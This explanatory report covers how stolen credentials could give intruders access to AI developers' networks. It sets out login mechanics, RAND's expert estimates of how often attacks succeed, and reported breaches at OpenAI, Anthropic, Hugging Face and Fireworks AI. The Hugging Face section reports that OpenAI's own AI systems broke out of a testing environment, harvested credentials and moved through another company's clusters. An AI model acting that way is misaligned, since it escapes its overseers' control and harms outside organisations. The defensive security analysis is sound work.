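# Credential theft and identity compromise as routes into AI developers' networks

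## Credentials, logins and the networks of AI developers

Credential theft is the taking of anything a computer system accepts as proof of identity, such as a password, a login code, a key, or the token a browser keeps after login. The result is identity compromise, in which an outsider can act inside an organisation's systems under a real employee's name. Both are old problems in computer security, but they matter especially to companies that train large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because these companies hold files that a thief can copy once and use indefinitely, and many of their researchers need daily access to the machines that produce those files.

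An intruder with a working credential does not have to find a software flaw, because the developer's systems let them in as an employee. What the intruder can do next depends on which credential they hold, how long it keeps working and which parts of the network accept it. Their goal also matters, since reading a company's chat messages is much easier than copying its best model.

### One login, step by step

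Most large companies route staff logins through an identity provider, a central service that checks who someone is and passes the result to other services. With this arrangement, called single sign-on, one login gives access to many services. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) names Microsoft's Entra ID as the company's identity provider.

When a researcher types her password, the identity provider compares it with its own record. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the login rules for federal agencies, and private companies can choose to follow them. Under NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the provider may keep only a salted hash of the password, which is a scrambled value, computed with a random addition, that nobody can turn back into the password. Someone who copies the provider's database has to guess passwords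 and test each guess. Passwords are easier to steal from the researcher's laptop, because a browser that fills them in has to keep them in recoverable form, and malware running under her account can often read what the browser reads. She may also type her password into a fake page. NIST forbids providers from requiring routine password changes and has them force a change only on evidence of compromise, so a stolen password can work until somebody notices.

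The provider then asks for a second proof, which makes this a login with multi-factor authentication (MFA). If she uses a code from a phone app, the phone and the provider both compute the code from the same secret key, so a thief could copy the key from either. If she uses a push approval, she accepts a request that the provider sends to her phone. NIST no longer allows the version in which users only compare two numbers and tap "approve", because attackers sent request after request until some users accepted one to make them stop. Users now have to copy a number from one screen to the other. A hardware security key holds a private key that never leaves the device, and the provider stores only the matching public key, which is of no use to a thief. The device's answer is also valid only for the genuine site.

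That last property makes the hardware key phishing-resistant. NIST does not class passwords, app codes, texted codes or push approvals as phishing-resistant, and the discussion of phishing experiments covers how attackers get past them. Newer passkeys, which can sync between a person's devices, also resist fake sites, but software can export their private keys. For that reason, the NIST standard, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), bars them from the highest of its three levels of login assurance.

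Once both checks succeed, the identity provider sends the browser a session token. The browser saves it on the laptop, usually as a cookie, and attaches it to every later request so that the researcher does not have to log in again for each page. Most session tokens are bearer tokens, which the service accepts from whoever presents them. An attacker who steals one can therefore use the researcher's login without passing either check. Attackers can steal tokens with malware that copies the browser's files, or with a fake login page that relays her entries to the real one. An emerging specification for device-bound sessions would partly address this problem by requiring the browser to prove that it holds a key stored on the laptop, so a copied token would fail on another machine.

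Next she opens the company chat. The chat service redirects her browser to the identity provider, which finds the live session and returns a signed statement that she has logged in. The chat service accepts the statement, starts its own session and sets a token. The same happens when she opens her documents and the code repository. By mid-morning the laptop holds a separate token for each service, and each works without the others.

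Temoshok and colleagues note that these sessions also end separately. If the security team ends the researcher's session at the identity provider, her chat session can continue. If it ends only the chat session, the browser may be able to get a new statement from the identity provider without her logging in again. Each service must decide how old a login it will accept. Suppose both the provider and the chat service allow 24 hours, but the chat service counts from the start of its own session. A session opened in the 23rd hour after login would then run until the 47th.

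The code repository adds another kind of secret, the access key. Programs on the researcher's laptop commonly use this long-lived string, saved in a file or a settings store, to fetch and upload code without a browser. Automated build systems also store keys. The researcher may also have given an outside app, such as a meeting assistant, delegated access to her calendar and documents. The app's operator usually keeps the resulting token on its own servers, so a break-in there can expose the AI developer's documents without touching the researcher's laptop or password.

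The last system is the research cluster, the shared computers on which staff train and test models. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its staff connect through a virtual private network and that an account's role determines what it may do on the cluster. The jobs they start often run under service accounts, which are identities for programs, and continue after the person has left. OpenAI keeps the secrets for these accounts in a key-management service that releases them only to authorised users and workloads. An intruder who takes over a researcher's account starts with her permissions, and may gain others if one of her jobs can read a secret that she cannot.

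### How long each credential lasts

The table lists the eight kinds of credential that appear in this login. The time limits for codes, push approvals and session tokens come from NIST, but a private developer can choose longer or shorter ones.

| Credential | How long it works | What else a thief needs |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Until the owner changes it | The second factor, wherever the service asks for one |
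| One-time code | One use; ten minutes at most if sent by text message | The password, and speed |
| Push approval | One login, within ten minutes | The password, and the owner's cooperation on the phone |
| Hardware key | Until the company removes it from the account | The physical device, plus its PIN or fingerprint or the account password |
| Session token | 12 hours, 24 hours or 30 days, by level of assurance | Usually nothing; the original device, if the session is device-bound |
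| Access key | Until its expiry date, if it has one, or until someone revokes it | Usually nothing |
| Service account | As long as the program needs it; its tokens may last minutes or years | A copy of its key or token, or control of a machine that runs under it |
| Delegated access | Until it expires or someone withdraws it, often long after the user logs out | Usually nothing beyond the token; sometimes the app's own secret |

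Temoshok and colleagues recommend the 30-day and 24-hour session limits but make the 12-hour limit, for logins at the highest level, mandatory. They also recommend closing a session after one hour of inactivity at the middle level and after 15 minutes at the highest. The idle limit protects an unattended laptop but does little against a thief who is actively using a copied token, because activity resets the clock and leaves only the overall limit in effect.

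Temoshok and colleagues warn that an app's delegated-access tokens may stay valid long after the user's session has ended, and that a service should not treat such a token as a sign that the user is present. If a company responds to a suspected theft by changing the employee's password, the connected apps and access keys may therefore still work unless its systems revoke them at the same time.

Developers can avoid some long-lived keys for programs. OpenAI's customer guide *Configuring workload identity federation for Microsoft Azure* describes how a program can exchange a token from its cloud platform for a short-lived OpenAI access token. The program then doesn't need a permanent OpenAI key stored in a file, where someone could find it. This limits how long a copied secret works, but an intruder who controls the machine could presumably keep requesting new tokens.

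### Five zones of a developer's network

No developer publishes a full plan of its network, though OpenAI has published more than most. According to its job advertisement for a principal security engineer, OpenAI's infrastructure security team protects research and production environments, supercomputing clusters, data centres, networking, storage, and the pathways to model weights and user data. One can sketch five zones from such descriptions, though the real boundaries will differ from company to company.

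**Office applications.** These include email, chat, shared documents and calendars, which commonly run on cloud services that the developer rents from other firms. Staff often reach them from an ordinary browser, and single sign-on may be the only access control. Nearly every employee has an account, including people in sales and recruitment who never work with models.

**Source code.** This zone holds the repository with the code for training and running models, and the build systems that test new code and install it elsewhere. The build systems hold secrets for other zones, so OpenAI restricts who can create or start its infrastructure pipelines. It also requires approval from more than one person before code enters the branch it deploys.

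The **research cluster** is where researchers run experiments on large numbers of specialised processors. OpenAI runs its clusters on Microsoft's Azure cloud and manages them with Kubernetes, widely used software for distributing jobs across many machines. This is the hardest zone to secure because the work changes constantly. OpenAI writes that research may require exceptions to its rules, with other controls to compensate.

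Training jobs save the model's state at intervals as checkpoints, each containing a full set of the weights at that moment. At OpenAI, private network links connect weight storage to the research environment, and staff need separate approval to access the storage.

**Serving systems** load finished weights and answer requests from customers and staff. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, notes in its study of how to protect weights that the need to keep models constantly online limits how far a developer can isolate them.

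People and programs connect the zones. Code moves from the repository to the cluster, jobs in the cluster write to storage, and finished models move from storage to the serving machines, each time under a service account. These connections are natural paths for an intruder moving from the first account or machine to others in the same organisation, which security specialists call lateral movement. Intruders can also use passwords pasted into chat messages to do this.

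Access arrangements also change over time. OpenAI's description dates from June 2024 and is presented as a snapshot. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reports that the company has since removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment and reduced standing privileges, which are rights an account holds all the time rather than only for a particular task. OpenAI made these changes mainly to contain its own increasingly capable models, but they also matter for stolen logins because an intruder gets whatever rights the account holds when it is stolen.

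### Model weights, and why nobody can recall a copy

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and they hold what it has learned. The code describes how to combine the weights with a user's input, and it produces nothing useful without them. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model without its developer.

RAND focused its study on weights because they embody nearly all the expense of building a model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use a stolen copy, a thief would need only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND estimated the cost of running a model of that generation at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). An attacker might be able to infer the architecture from the weights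 themselves.

A developer can cancel a stolen password or access key within minutes of learning about the theft, but it cannot cancel stolen model weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that when companies publish a model's weights, hosting sites can take the files down, but downloaded copies remain in use and later corrections may not reach them. Anyone holding the weights can also retrain the model to remove its refusals of harmful requests. The same is true of stolen weights, except that the developer had decided not to release the model, possibly because of what it can do.

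The weights of leading models already ran to terabytes when RAND wrote, and it expected them to grow. Their size helps defenders somewhat, because moving that much data takes time and leaves traces in network records. By contrast, RAND observes that an engineer can memorize a description of the architecture and leave with it.

### Four different prizes

News reports tend to use "breach" for intrusions with very different results. An intruder with an employee's login may be after any of four things, each requiring different access.

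An intruder needs access only to a company's office applications to read its internal discussions, and one session token for the mail or chat service can be enough. Bengio and colleagues mention an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems as an example of a security breach at a leading AI company. Depending on what people write down, the intruder may find research results, plans, descriptions of an architecture, or passwords for other systems. The intruder still knows what they have read after the company shuts them out.

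To read source code, an intruder needs an account or an access key with rights to the repository. RAND cites press reports of source-code intrusions at Google and Microsoft to show that heavy spending on security does not prevent them. Code can reveal a model's architecture and training methods, which are one of the two things a thief who had only the weights would still lack. The weights are normally stored elsewhere because the files are too large for a code repository. Changing code is more serious than reading it, since the altered program may later run in the cluster with rights that the intruder never had.

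Someone querying a model sends requests and receives answers, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. The developer can log the requests, apply its safeguards and end the access. Querying may involve little of the internal network, as a case from April 2026 shows. Members of a private online forum used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected testers. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting, they got in through the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates models for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) adds that the group guessed the model's location from previously leaked information about Anthropic's practices.

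Bloomberg's account relied on one person familiar with the matter, supported by documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication of activity beyond the contractor's environment. If the account is right, a person entitled to the login appears to have shared it willingly. Temoshok and colleagues say their standard is not meant to prevent such sharing, and that few technical controls can detect or stop it.

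Enough queries can also let an attacker approximate the model itself. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes extraction, which attempts to recover the weights from a model's answers, and distillation, which trains a second model to imitate the first. Most of the experts RAND consulted agreed that the feasibility of attacks specific to AI was very uncertain.

To copy a model's weights, an attacker needs read access to checkpoint storage or to a machine that has the weights loaded, and a way to move terabytes out of the network. A researcher's login may give that read access, or only the right to request it. Developers can let people use a model without letting them read its files, and RAND found that most uses of weights do not require unrestricted access to the whole set.

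Little is publicly known about thefts of model weights, the fourth target. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. In 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked and could not be recovered. The press reports it cites are about a language model from Meta and one from the French company Mistral. The two statements are compatible if a leak by someone who already had the files does not count as theft. Neither source would include thefts that went undetected or that a company kept secret.

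## Expert estimates of how often credential attacks succeed

Too few thefts of model weights are publicly known to work out from past cases how often a stolen login leads to one. The most detailed figures come from expert judgement. For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security officials, security specialists from industry and senior staff at leading AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, which it calls attack vectors, in nine categories ranging from software flaws to bribery and military takeover. One category, "Compromising Existing Credentials", covers the abuse of passwords, keys and cookies that a company legitimately assigned to a user. RAND estimated how likely attackers of different strength are to succeed with each vector.

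### Five classes of attacker

RAND ranks attackers by operational capacity (OC), which combines the skill, time, money and existing access behind a single operation. A skilled group that puts little effort into a target therefore ranks low for that operation.

| Class | Roughly comparable to | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
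| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with state support | A year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored groups, intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise |

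OC3 includes both outside gangs and insiders. An insider has much less money and expertise than a gang but starts with access to sensitive systems. RAND groups them because a company needs to invest about as much to defend against one as the other.

### Ways to misuse a real credential

Social engineering is one of four vectors in the credentials category. The attacker gets an employee to do something that lets the attacker in, such as typing a password into a fake page. Amateurs can run mass campaigns, while more careful attackers tailor the message to a person or company. RAND gives Uber's 2022 breach as an example of a tailored attack. The intruder obtained credentials through phishing, used more social engineering to get past a second factor in an authentication app, and then used the login to reach Uber's security software and run code on new machines. RAND also cites a $400-a-month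 criminal service that provides phishing tools able to defeat multi-factor authentication.

Attackers can guess or crack passwords without any help from the employee. They try default passwords, common passwords and variations on personal details, and can work much faster with a stolen copy of the hashed passwords. RAND cites a dataset in which 6% of passwords came from the 1,000 most common and 54% from the 10 million most common. In the 2014 attack on Sony, a self-spreading program guessed passwords for Windows file-sharing connections.

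An attacker can also find credentials left exposed. Employees write passwords down, programmers publish keys with their code, and poorly designed systems let outsiders read secrets in transit. In 2021, a misconfigured server exposed credentials for the internal systems of Verkada, a security-camera company, giving outsiders access to customers' private data.

RAND calls the fourth vector "expanding illegitimate access", in which an attacker uses limited access to get a better credential. In the breach of LastPass, a password-manager company, the attacker exploited outdated software on an employee's personal computer to record keystrokes, then used the captured password to open sensitive company material. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. Experts also told RAND about "break glass" access, which lets certain staff, sometimes in legal or compliance departments,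 reach all the relevant encryption keys in an emergency. These accounts can bypass most other defences, and some of the people who hold them know little about security.

Attacks through less secure alternative logins belong to a separate category, for attacks that bypass the main security system. These logins include account recovery, emergency access, and old interfaces without a second factor. For example, attackers got into the software company Citrix by trying common passwords against many accounts through an old email protocol.

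### The scores

RAND scored each vector from 1 to 5 for every class of attacker. Each score stands for a range of probabilities, shown beside it in the table.

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 (40–60%) | 4 (60–80%) | 5 (over 80%) | 5 (over 80%) | 5 (over 80%) |
| Password guessing and cracking | 2 (20–40%) | 2 (20–40%) | 3 (40–60%) | 3 (40–60%) | 4 (60–80%) |
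| Exposed credentials | 3 (40–60%) | 3 (40–60%) | 4 (60–80%) | 5 (over 80%) | 5 (over 80%) |
| Expanding illegitimate access | 2 (20–40%) | 3 (40–60%) | 5 (over 80%) | 5 (over 80%) | 5 (over 80%) |
| Less secure alternative logins | 1 (up to 20%) | 1 (up to 20%) | 2 (20–40%) | 3 (40–60%) | 4 (60–80%) |

Credential attacks rank very high among the 38 vectors. For OC3, only social engineering and expanding access score 5. For amateurs, the highest score is 3, shared by social engineering, exposed credentials, and attacks on software that a company has failed to update.

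Each score estimates the chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company that meets only RAND's lowest security level, SL1. Such a company already has multi-factor authentication and single sign-on, so even the 40–60% estimate for amateur social engineering assumes that staff use a second factor.

An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights. Taking over a useful account counts even if several obstacles remain, but running code on a random company device with no useful permissions does not. A score of 5 for social engineering therefore does not mean that a criminal group has an 80% chance of stealing a model.

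Multiplying the scores for each step to estimate the chance of a whole theft would count some steps twice, because a score already allows for the attacker's ability to carry out any earlier attacks it depends on. For example, the 2 for an amateur who tries to expand access already includes the difficulty of getting a foothold. Scores also include the attacker's willingness to bear the cost and risk, so a low score may reflect an unattractive method as well as a difficult one.

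RAND describes the attacker as an arbitrary actor from the class in its note to the scores, but as the actor in the class most capable of that attack in its longer explanation. The difference matters most for OC3. If the score of 5 for expanding access partly reflects insiders, who start with an account, it may be too high for an outside gang.

### From one attempt to many

RAND notes that when many operations of one class are likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the score for a single operation. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, if ten amateurs each have a 40% chance, the bottom of the range for social engineering, the chance that all ten fail is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.4%.

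The chance of success can also add up over repeated attempts at vectors with a score of 1. RAND describes these vectors as likely infeasible, but the score covers success probabilities of up to 20%. Ten independent attempts at 10% each would give a 65% chance of at least one success.

Real attempts are not independent, because attackers who target the same company face the same login system. Suppose that any amateur could break into 40% of companies and none could break into the rest. An attempt on a randomly chosen company would still succeed 40% of the time, but ten attempts on that company would be no more likely to succeed than one. In a milder case, each attempt has a 70% chance of success at half of companies and a 10% chance at the other half. The average is again 40%, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 83%.

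All three results are consistent with the same score because the score doesn't show how much companies differ. Attempts can also affect one another. A clumsy phishing email may lead the security team to warn staff, which makes the next attempt harder, or an attacker may sell what they learned to someone else. The 99.4% is best understood as the result if companies were all alike and nobody learned from earlier attempts.

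### How the experts arrived at the numbers

The experts first scored the vectors themselves, then commented on draft scores, and finally discussed them at workshops. Most commented on only a minority of vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on estimates they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or verbal opinions, so RAND did not compute a true average and calls the result a conceptual "center of mass" of shared opinion. Seeing the draft scores may have biased the experts toward them.

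RAND disregarded opinions that existing evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not do something it had already done several times. This is reasonable, but it probably corrects low scores more often than high ones, because one known success can refute a claim that an attack is infeasible. Showing that an attack works only 30% of the time rather than 70% would require counting failures, which few companies publish.

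The real-world examples have the same limitation. Nearly all are successes, so they show that attackers use a method but not how often it fails. RAND did not test the scores against outcomes. Such a test would be difficult, because a company that blocks a phishing email rarely learns whether an amateur or an intelligence agency sent it.

RAND thinks its assessments may be too low. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they know of by well-resourced states never become public. Any underestimate matters less for most credential scores, since social engineering, exposed credentials and expanding access already have the highest score for OC4 and OC5.

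The experts disagreed relatively little about digital attacks, including credential attacks, and agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about states. They worked for governments, security firms and competing AI companies, and some presumably knew of incidents that the others did not, so their agreement is some evidence for the estimates. But they had also read many of the same incident reports, so they may have agreed on figures that are wrong. The ranking of the attacks is probably more reliable than the percentages.

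### Authentication at the first three security levels

RAND's security levels describe the protection needed against each class of attacker. A system at SL2, for example, can likely thwart most operations by OC2 attackers. RAND first placed defences against each vector at the lowest level whose class of attacker has a score above 1 for that vector, then adjusted the levels with the experts.

**SL1** includes multi-factor authentication, single sign-on, good password practice, limits on sharing accounts, and least privilege, meaning each account should have only the permissions its owner needs.

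SL2 adds strong password enforcement and email security tools. RAND's example of the login required for sensitive interactions with weights is a phishing-resistant hardware key. SL2 also includes logging all sensitive interactions and running drills to identify employees who break security rules.

**SL3** adds stringent controls on who may use the approved interfaces to the weights, including authorisation by several people. The company network must also authenticate devices or users before they connect. RAND tells companies at this level to assume that attackers have unexpected access, and notes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as them, as someone with a stolen login does. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level.

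The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. At SL3, some wanted slightly more protection and others slightly less.

Because alternative logins score 1 for OC1 and OC2, the placement rule by itself would not call for specific defences against them until SL3. But a caller who persuades a help desk to reset an employee's password is using both social engineering, which scores 5 for OC3, and an alternative login, which scores 2. RAND does not score this combination separately. A company that relied only on the lower score could protect its main login well but leave its recovery procedure weak.

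The scores also can't be used to estimate how much each defence helps, because RAND estimated them only for a company at SL1. OpenAI and other leading AI developers may already be better protected, so their odds of being successfully phished could be lower than those in the table. Estimating how much lower would require other evidence, such as experiments with different second factors.

### Stealing ideas instead of weights

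A partly overlapping team at the same organisation later applied the framework to algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines these as techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as a more efficient way to train them. It lists 44 attack vectors and five insight security levels, which use the same classes of attacker as the original framework.

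This makes an ordinary login more valuable to an attacker, because insights are spread across code, documents and messages. An attack that gains control of a laptop with no path to the weights might count as a failure in the 2024 scores, even though the laptop could contain such an insight.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartmentalisation their main principle, with limits on who can see which information that get stricter from level 2 to level 5. A stolen account then exposes less information, however it was stolen. The insight levels add to the weight levels, so a company would still need suitable login protection for its models. It could reasonably choose level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights if it thought attackers were more likely to target the weights.

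The experts in this study rated exploiting human weaknesses as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs, whereas RAND in 2024 gave bribery and extortion a score of 1 for OC1 and OC2. Insights can leak without coercion, through a conference talk or a casual conversation, so a thief who wants an idea may not need a credential.

The two sets of ratings are hard to compare. In the later study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop with 20 experts, ten in person and ten asynchronously. They asked for a yes-or-no rating of whether each vector was feasible, then converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. If all the experts thought an attack would work about 60% of the time, they might all answer yes and produce the highest rating. In the 2024 study, the same opinion would give a score of 3 or 4. The newer scale seems to measure how many experts consider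 an attack feasible more than how often it succeeds.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked a third group of experts, more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, which areas of AI security most needed work. None of the ten areas they ranked highest is specifically about the theft of staff credentials. The group may have regarded such theft as a general security problem that companies already know how to address. The fourth-ranked area, hardware that protects weights and other sensitive components while a model runs, could still limit what an intruder with a valid login can copy.

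The three studies share contributors, so their agreement on a point is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated groups would be. Sella Nevo is an author of all three, and at least three of the experts RAND thanked in 2024 are authors of the priorities paper. Dan Lahav, an author of that paper and of the 2024 report, co-founded Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies. Gekker and colleagues disclose that some of their recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's services, and say that RAND asked independent reviewers to check for this bias.

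## Reported intrusions at AI developers

Since 2023, several reports have described intrusions at AI developers or firms that serve them. These accounts usually come from the company itself or from people who worked there. Only some of the intrusions clearly involved a stolen credential, and in the best-known case nobody has said publicly how the intruder got in.

### The 2023 breach at OpenAI

Early in 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technologies. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, in a report that The Star also ran as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*. Two people familiar with the incident told the Times anonymously that the intruder took the details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest work, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI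 builds and stores its models.

OpenAI executives told staff about the breach at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and also told the board, according to a Reuters summary published by Insurance Journal, *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). They did not tell the public, because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not inform the FBI or other law enforcement. They believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the incident a national security threat.

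Reuters returned to the case in late 2026 with an investigation that The Indian Express published as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. It reported that the intruder took details about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only Slack channels available to the whole company. If so, any employee's account would have given the same access.

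None of these reports explains how the intruder got in. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, quotes a company spokesperson saying OpenAI had "identified and fixed the underlying issue". That issue could have been a stolen password or session token, a software flaw, or a badly configured forum, so the breach cannot be counted as a proven credential theft. It does suggest what a thief with an ordinary employee's login could have read at the time.

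Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical program manager at OpenAI, took the breach more seriously than the executives did. He sent the board a memo warning that OpenAI's defences were too weak to keep its secrets from China's government and other hostile states. According to The Indian Express, the memo was titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. He said the company had accused him of leaking other information and that the dismissal was politically motivated. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites a report in The Information that the alleged leak was to journalists. OpenAI told the Times that his security concerns did not lead to his departure and that it disagreed with many of the claims he had since made.

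The two sides were partly answering different questions, since the executives considered who had broken in and whether customers had suffered, while Aschenbrenner worried about who might break in next. If the intruder was a private individual, as the executives believed, this arguably supports his concern, because someone without a government's resources had obtained design details of a leading model. The breach is weaker evidence about the safety of the weights, because the reports do not say whether the intruder tried to go further and failed or never tried. Outsiders cannot check the executives' belief about who the intruder was, as OpenAI has not published its evidence.

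What was stolen depended on what employees had written in shared channels. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company had kept much of its research documentation on Slack and the code-hosting service GitHub. Some employees worried that motivated outsiders could find crucial information there. OpenAI and one of the five said the company has since restricted access to sensitive work.

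### A phishing campaign that OpenAI says failed

OpenAI disclosed in October 2024 that a suspected China-based group, known as SweetSpecter, had been "unsuccessfully spear phishing" employees at their personal and corporate email addresses (*Influence and cyber operations*, 2024). Spear phishing is phishing aimed at particular people. Fiegerman (2024), in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*, reports that the group posed as a ChatGPT user and sent staff customer-support emails. The emails contained malware designed to steal sensitive information, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says China-Backed Phishing Attempt Targeted Employees*. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether the malware would have copied passwords or session tokens.

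The Washington Times (2024) reports that OpenAI learned of the campaign from an unnamed source whose own security team had seen SweetSpecter sending the emails. OpenAI's security team then contacted the employees it believed were targets and found that existing controls had kept the messages out of their corporate email. That finding does not cover personal accounts, which a company's mail filters do not normally protect. For those accounts, the only information available is OpenAI's general statement that the phishing was unsuccessful.

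A separate case study, OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), reports that the company banned accounts that likely belonged to the group and had used its models to research vulnerabilities, write code and support spear phishing. The group was also sending phishing emails to governments around the world.

One failed campaign is consistent with RAND's estimate that state-backed attackers would succeed at social engineering more than 80% of the time. That estimate is for a company with only basic protection, and OpenAI probably had more. A group that targets many governments at once may also put little effort into any one company, which would lower its operational capacity for that attack.

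### Intrusions through suppliers

In November 2025, attackers obtained data about OpenAI's customers without entering OpenAI's network. OpenAI had been using Mixpanel, an analytics company, to track how people used the website for its programming interface. Mixpanel determined that attackers had used a phishing text message to compromise some of its internal systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025). *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025) notes that Mixpanel claims more than 11,000 corporate customers. Neither article says what the victim gave away, so it is unknown whether the attackers stole a credential.

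According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel became aware of the attacker on 9 November (SiliconANGLE says the 8th), told OpenAI that it was investigating, and handed over the affected dataset on 25 November. OpenAI published its notice the next day. The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. OpenAI said that it contained no passwords, API keys, session tokens or chats. In December the company clarified that the breach had affected some ChatGPT users as well as API users.

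Attackers could still use the dataset in a later theft. OpenAI warned its users that the names, addresses and identifiers could be used to write credible phishing messages. The company stopped using Mixpanel and said it was raising its security requirements for all vendors.

The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, described earlier, also involved a supplier, because the group reportedly used a contractor's login. Members of the group told Bloomberg they gained access on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced that it would give the model to more than 40 selected organisations, according to Tech Brew (2026). Bloomberg published its story on 21 April (Reuters, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). By then the group had used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and it reportedly still had access. Anthropic's statement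 referred to "a report claiming unauthorized access", which suggests that the company may have learned of the intrusion from journalists.

The Next Web reports that the group apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses. According to Fortune, the leaked information that helped them guess came from data that other hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training startup. These accounts are consistent if the contractor's access got the group into the supplier's environment and the guess helped them find the model there. In that case, the earlier theft from Mercor made a login at another supplier more useful.

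### Credentials collected after the break-in

Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, disclosed an intrusion on 16 July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker got in with a malicious dataset that exploited software flaws to run the attacker's code on one of the company's data-processing machines. The attacker then collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The attacker reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services use. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

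Hugging Face wrote that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack, but did not know which model powered it. Six days later, O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, reported that OpenAI had identified the intruder as its own AI systems, which had broken out of a testing environment. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often criminals or governments attack AI companies, but it shows how an intruder who starts with a software flaw can then use valid credentials. Defences against phishing would not have stopped the break-in, but limits on what each credential could access might have contained it.

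Fireworks AI, which runs and customises AI models for more than 10,000 customers, reported two connected intrusions in October 2026. This account comes from *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a summary of the company's 9 November notice. On 6 October, attackers used stolen internal credentials to read secrets that a small number of customers had stored for model-evaluation jobs. When Fireworks published a notice three days later, it had seen no sign that the attackers had reached accounts or model data. On 23 October, another company's cloud service, which hosted Fireworks's research machines, had a security incident. The next day, attackers used it to reach Fireworks's development environment and run their own job there. Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day.

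The notice of 9 November added billing records, parts of datasets and the unfinished model weights of a few customers to the list of data the attackers had accessed. Fireworks revoked the affected credentials and service accounts and removed excessive permissions. It has not explained in the published summaries how the attackers originally stole the internal credentials.

The attackers who breached Fireworks seem to have been more interested in gaining access to AI models than in stealing the models. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators attributed the attack to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. Fireworks linked it to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access to AI models and resell it while the victim pays for the computing. Google's security researchers have seen such attacks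 run up fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which retells a Bloomberg report, says instead that nobody had yet identified who was responsible for the second intrusion.

Some of the damage spread to Fireworks's customers. Инк, a Russian business publication, reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had given Fireworks an access key that the attackers obtained. The attackers then used credentials found in the exposed data to publish a malicious extension. Uber notified almost 150,000 drivers that the attackers had taken personal data, including licence numbers.

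The Fireworks AI hack exposed transcripts of conversations between users of Notion, a maker of workplace software, and its AI assistant. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) points out that these could contain further credentials, since people sometimes paste passwords and keys into chats. Deleting the transcripts would not cancel those credentials, so users would have to replace each one at the service that issued it.

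### Employees and invited testers

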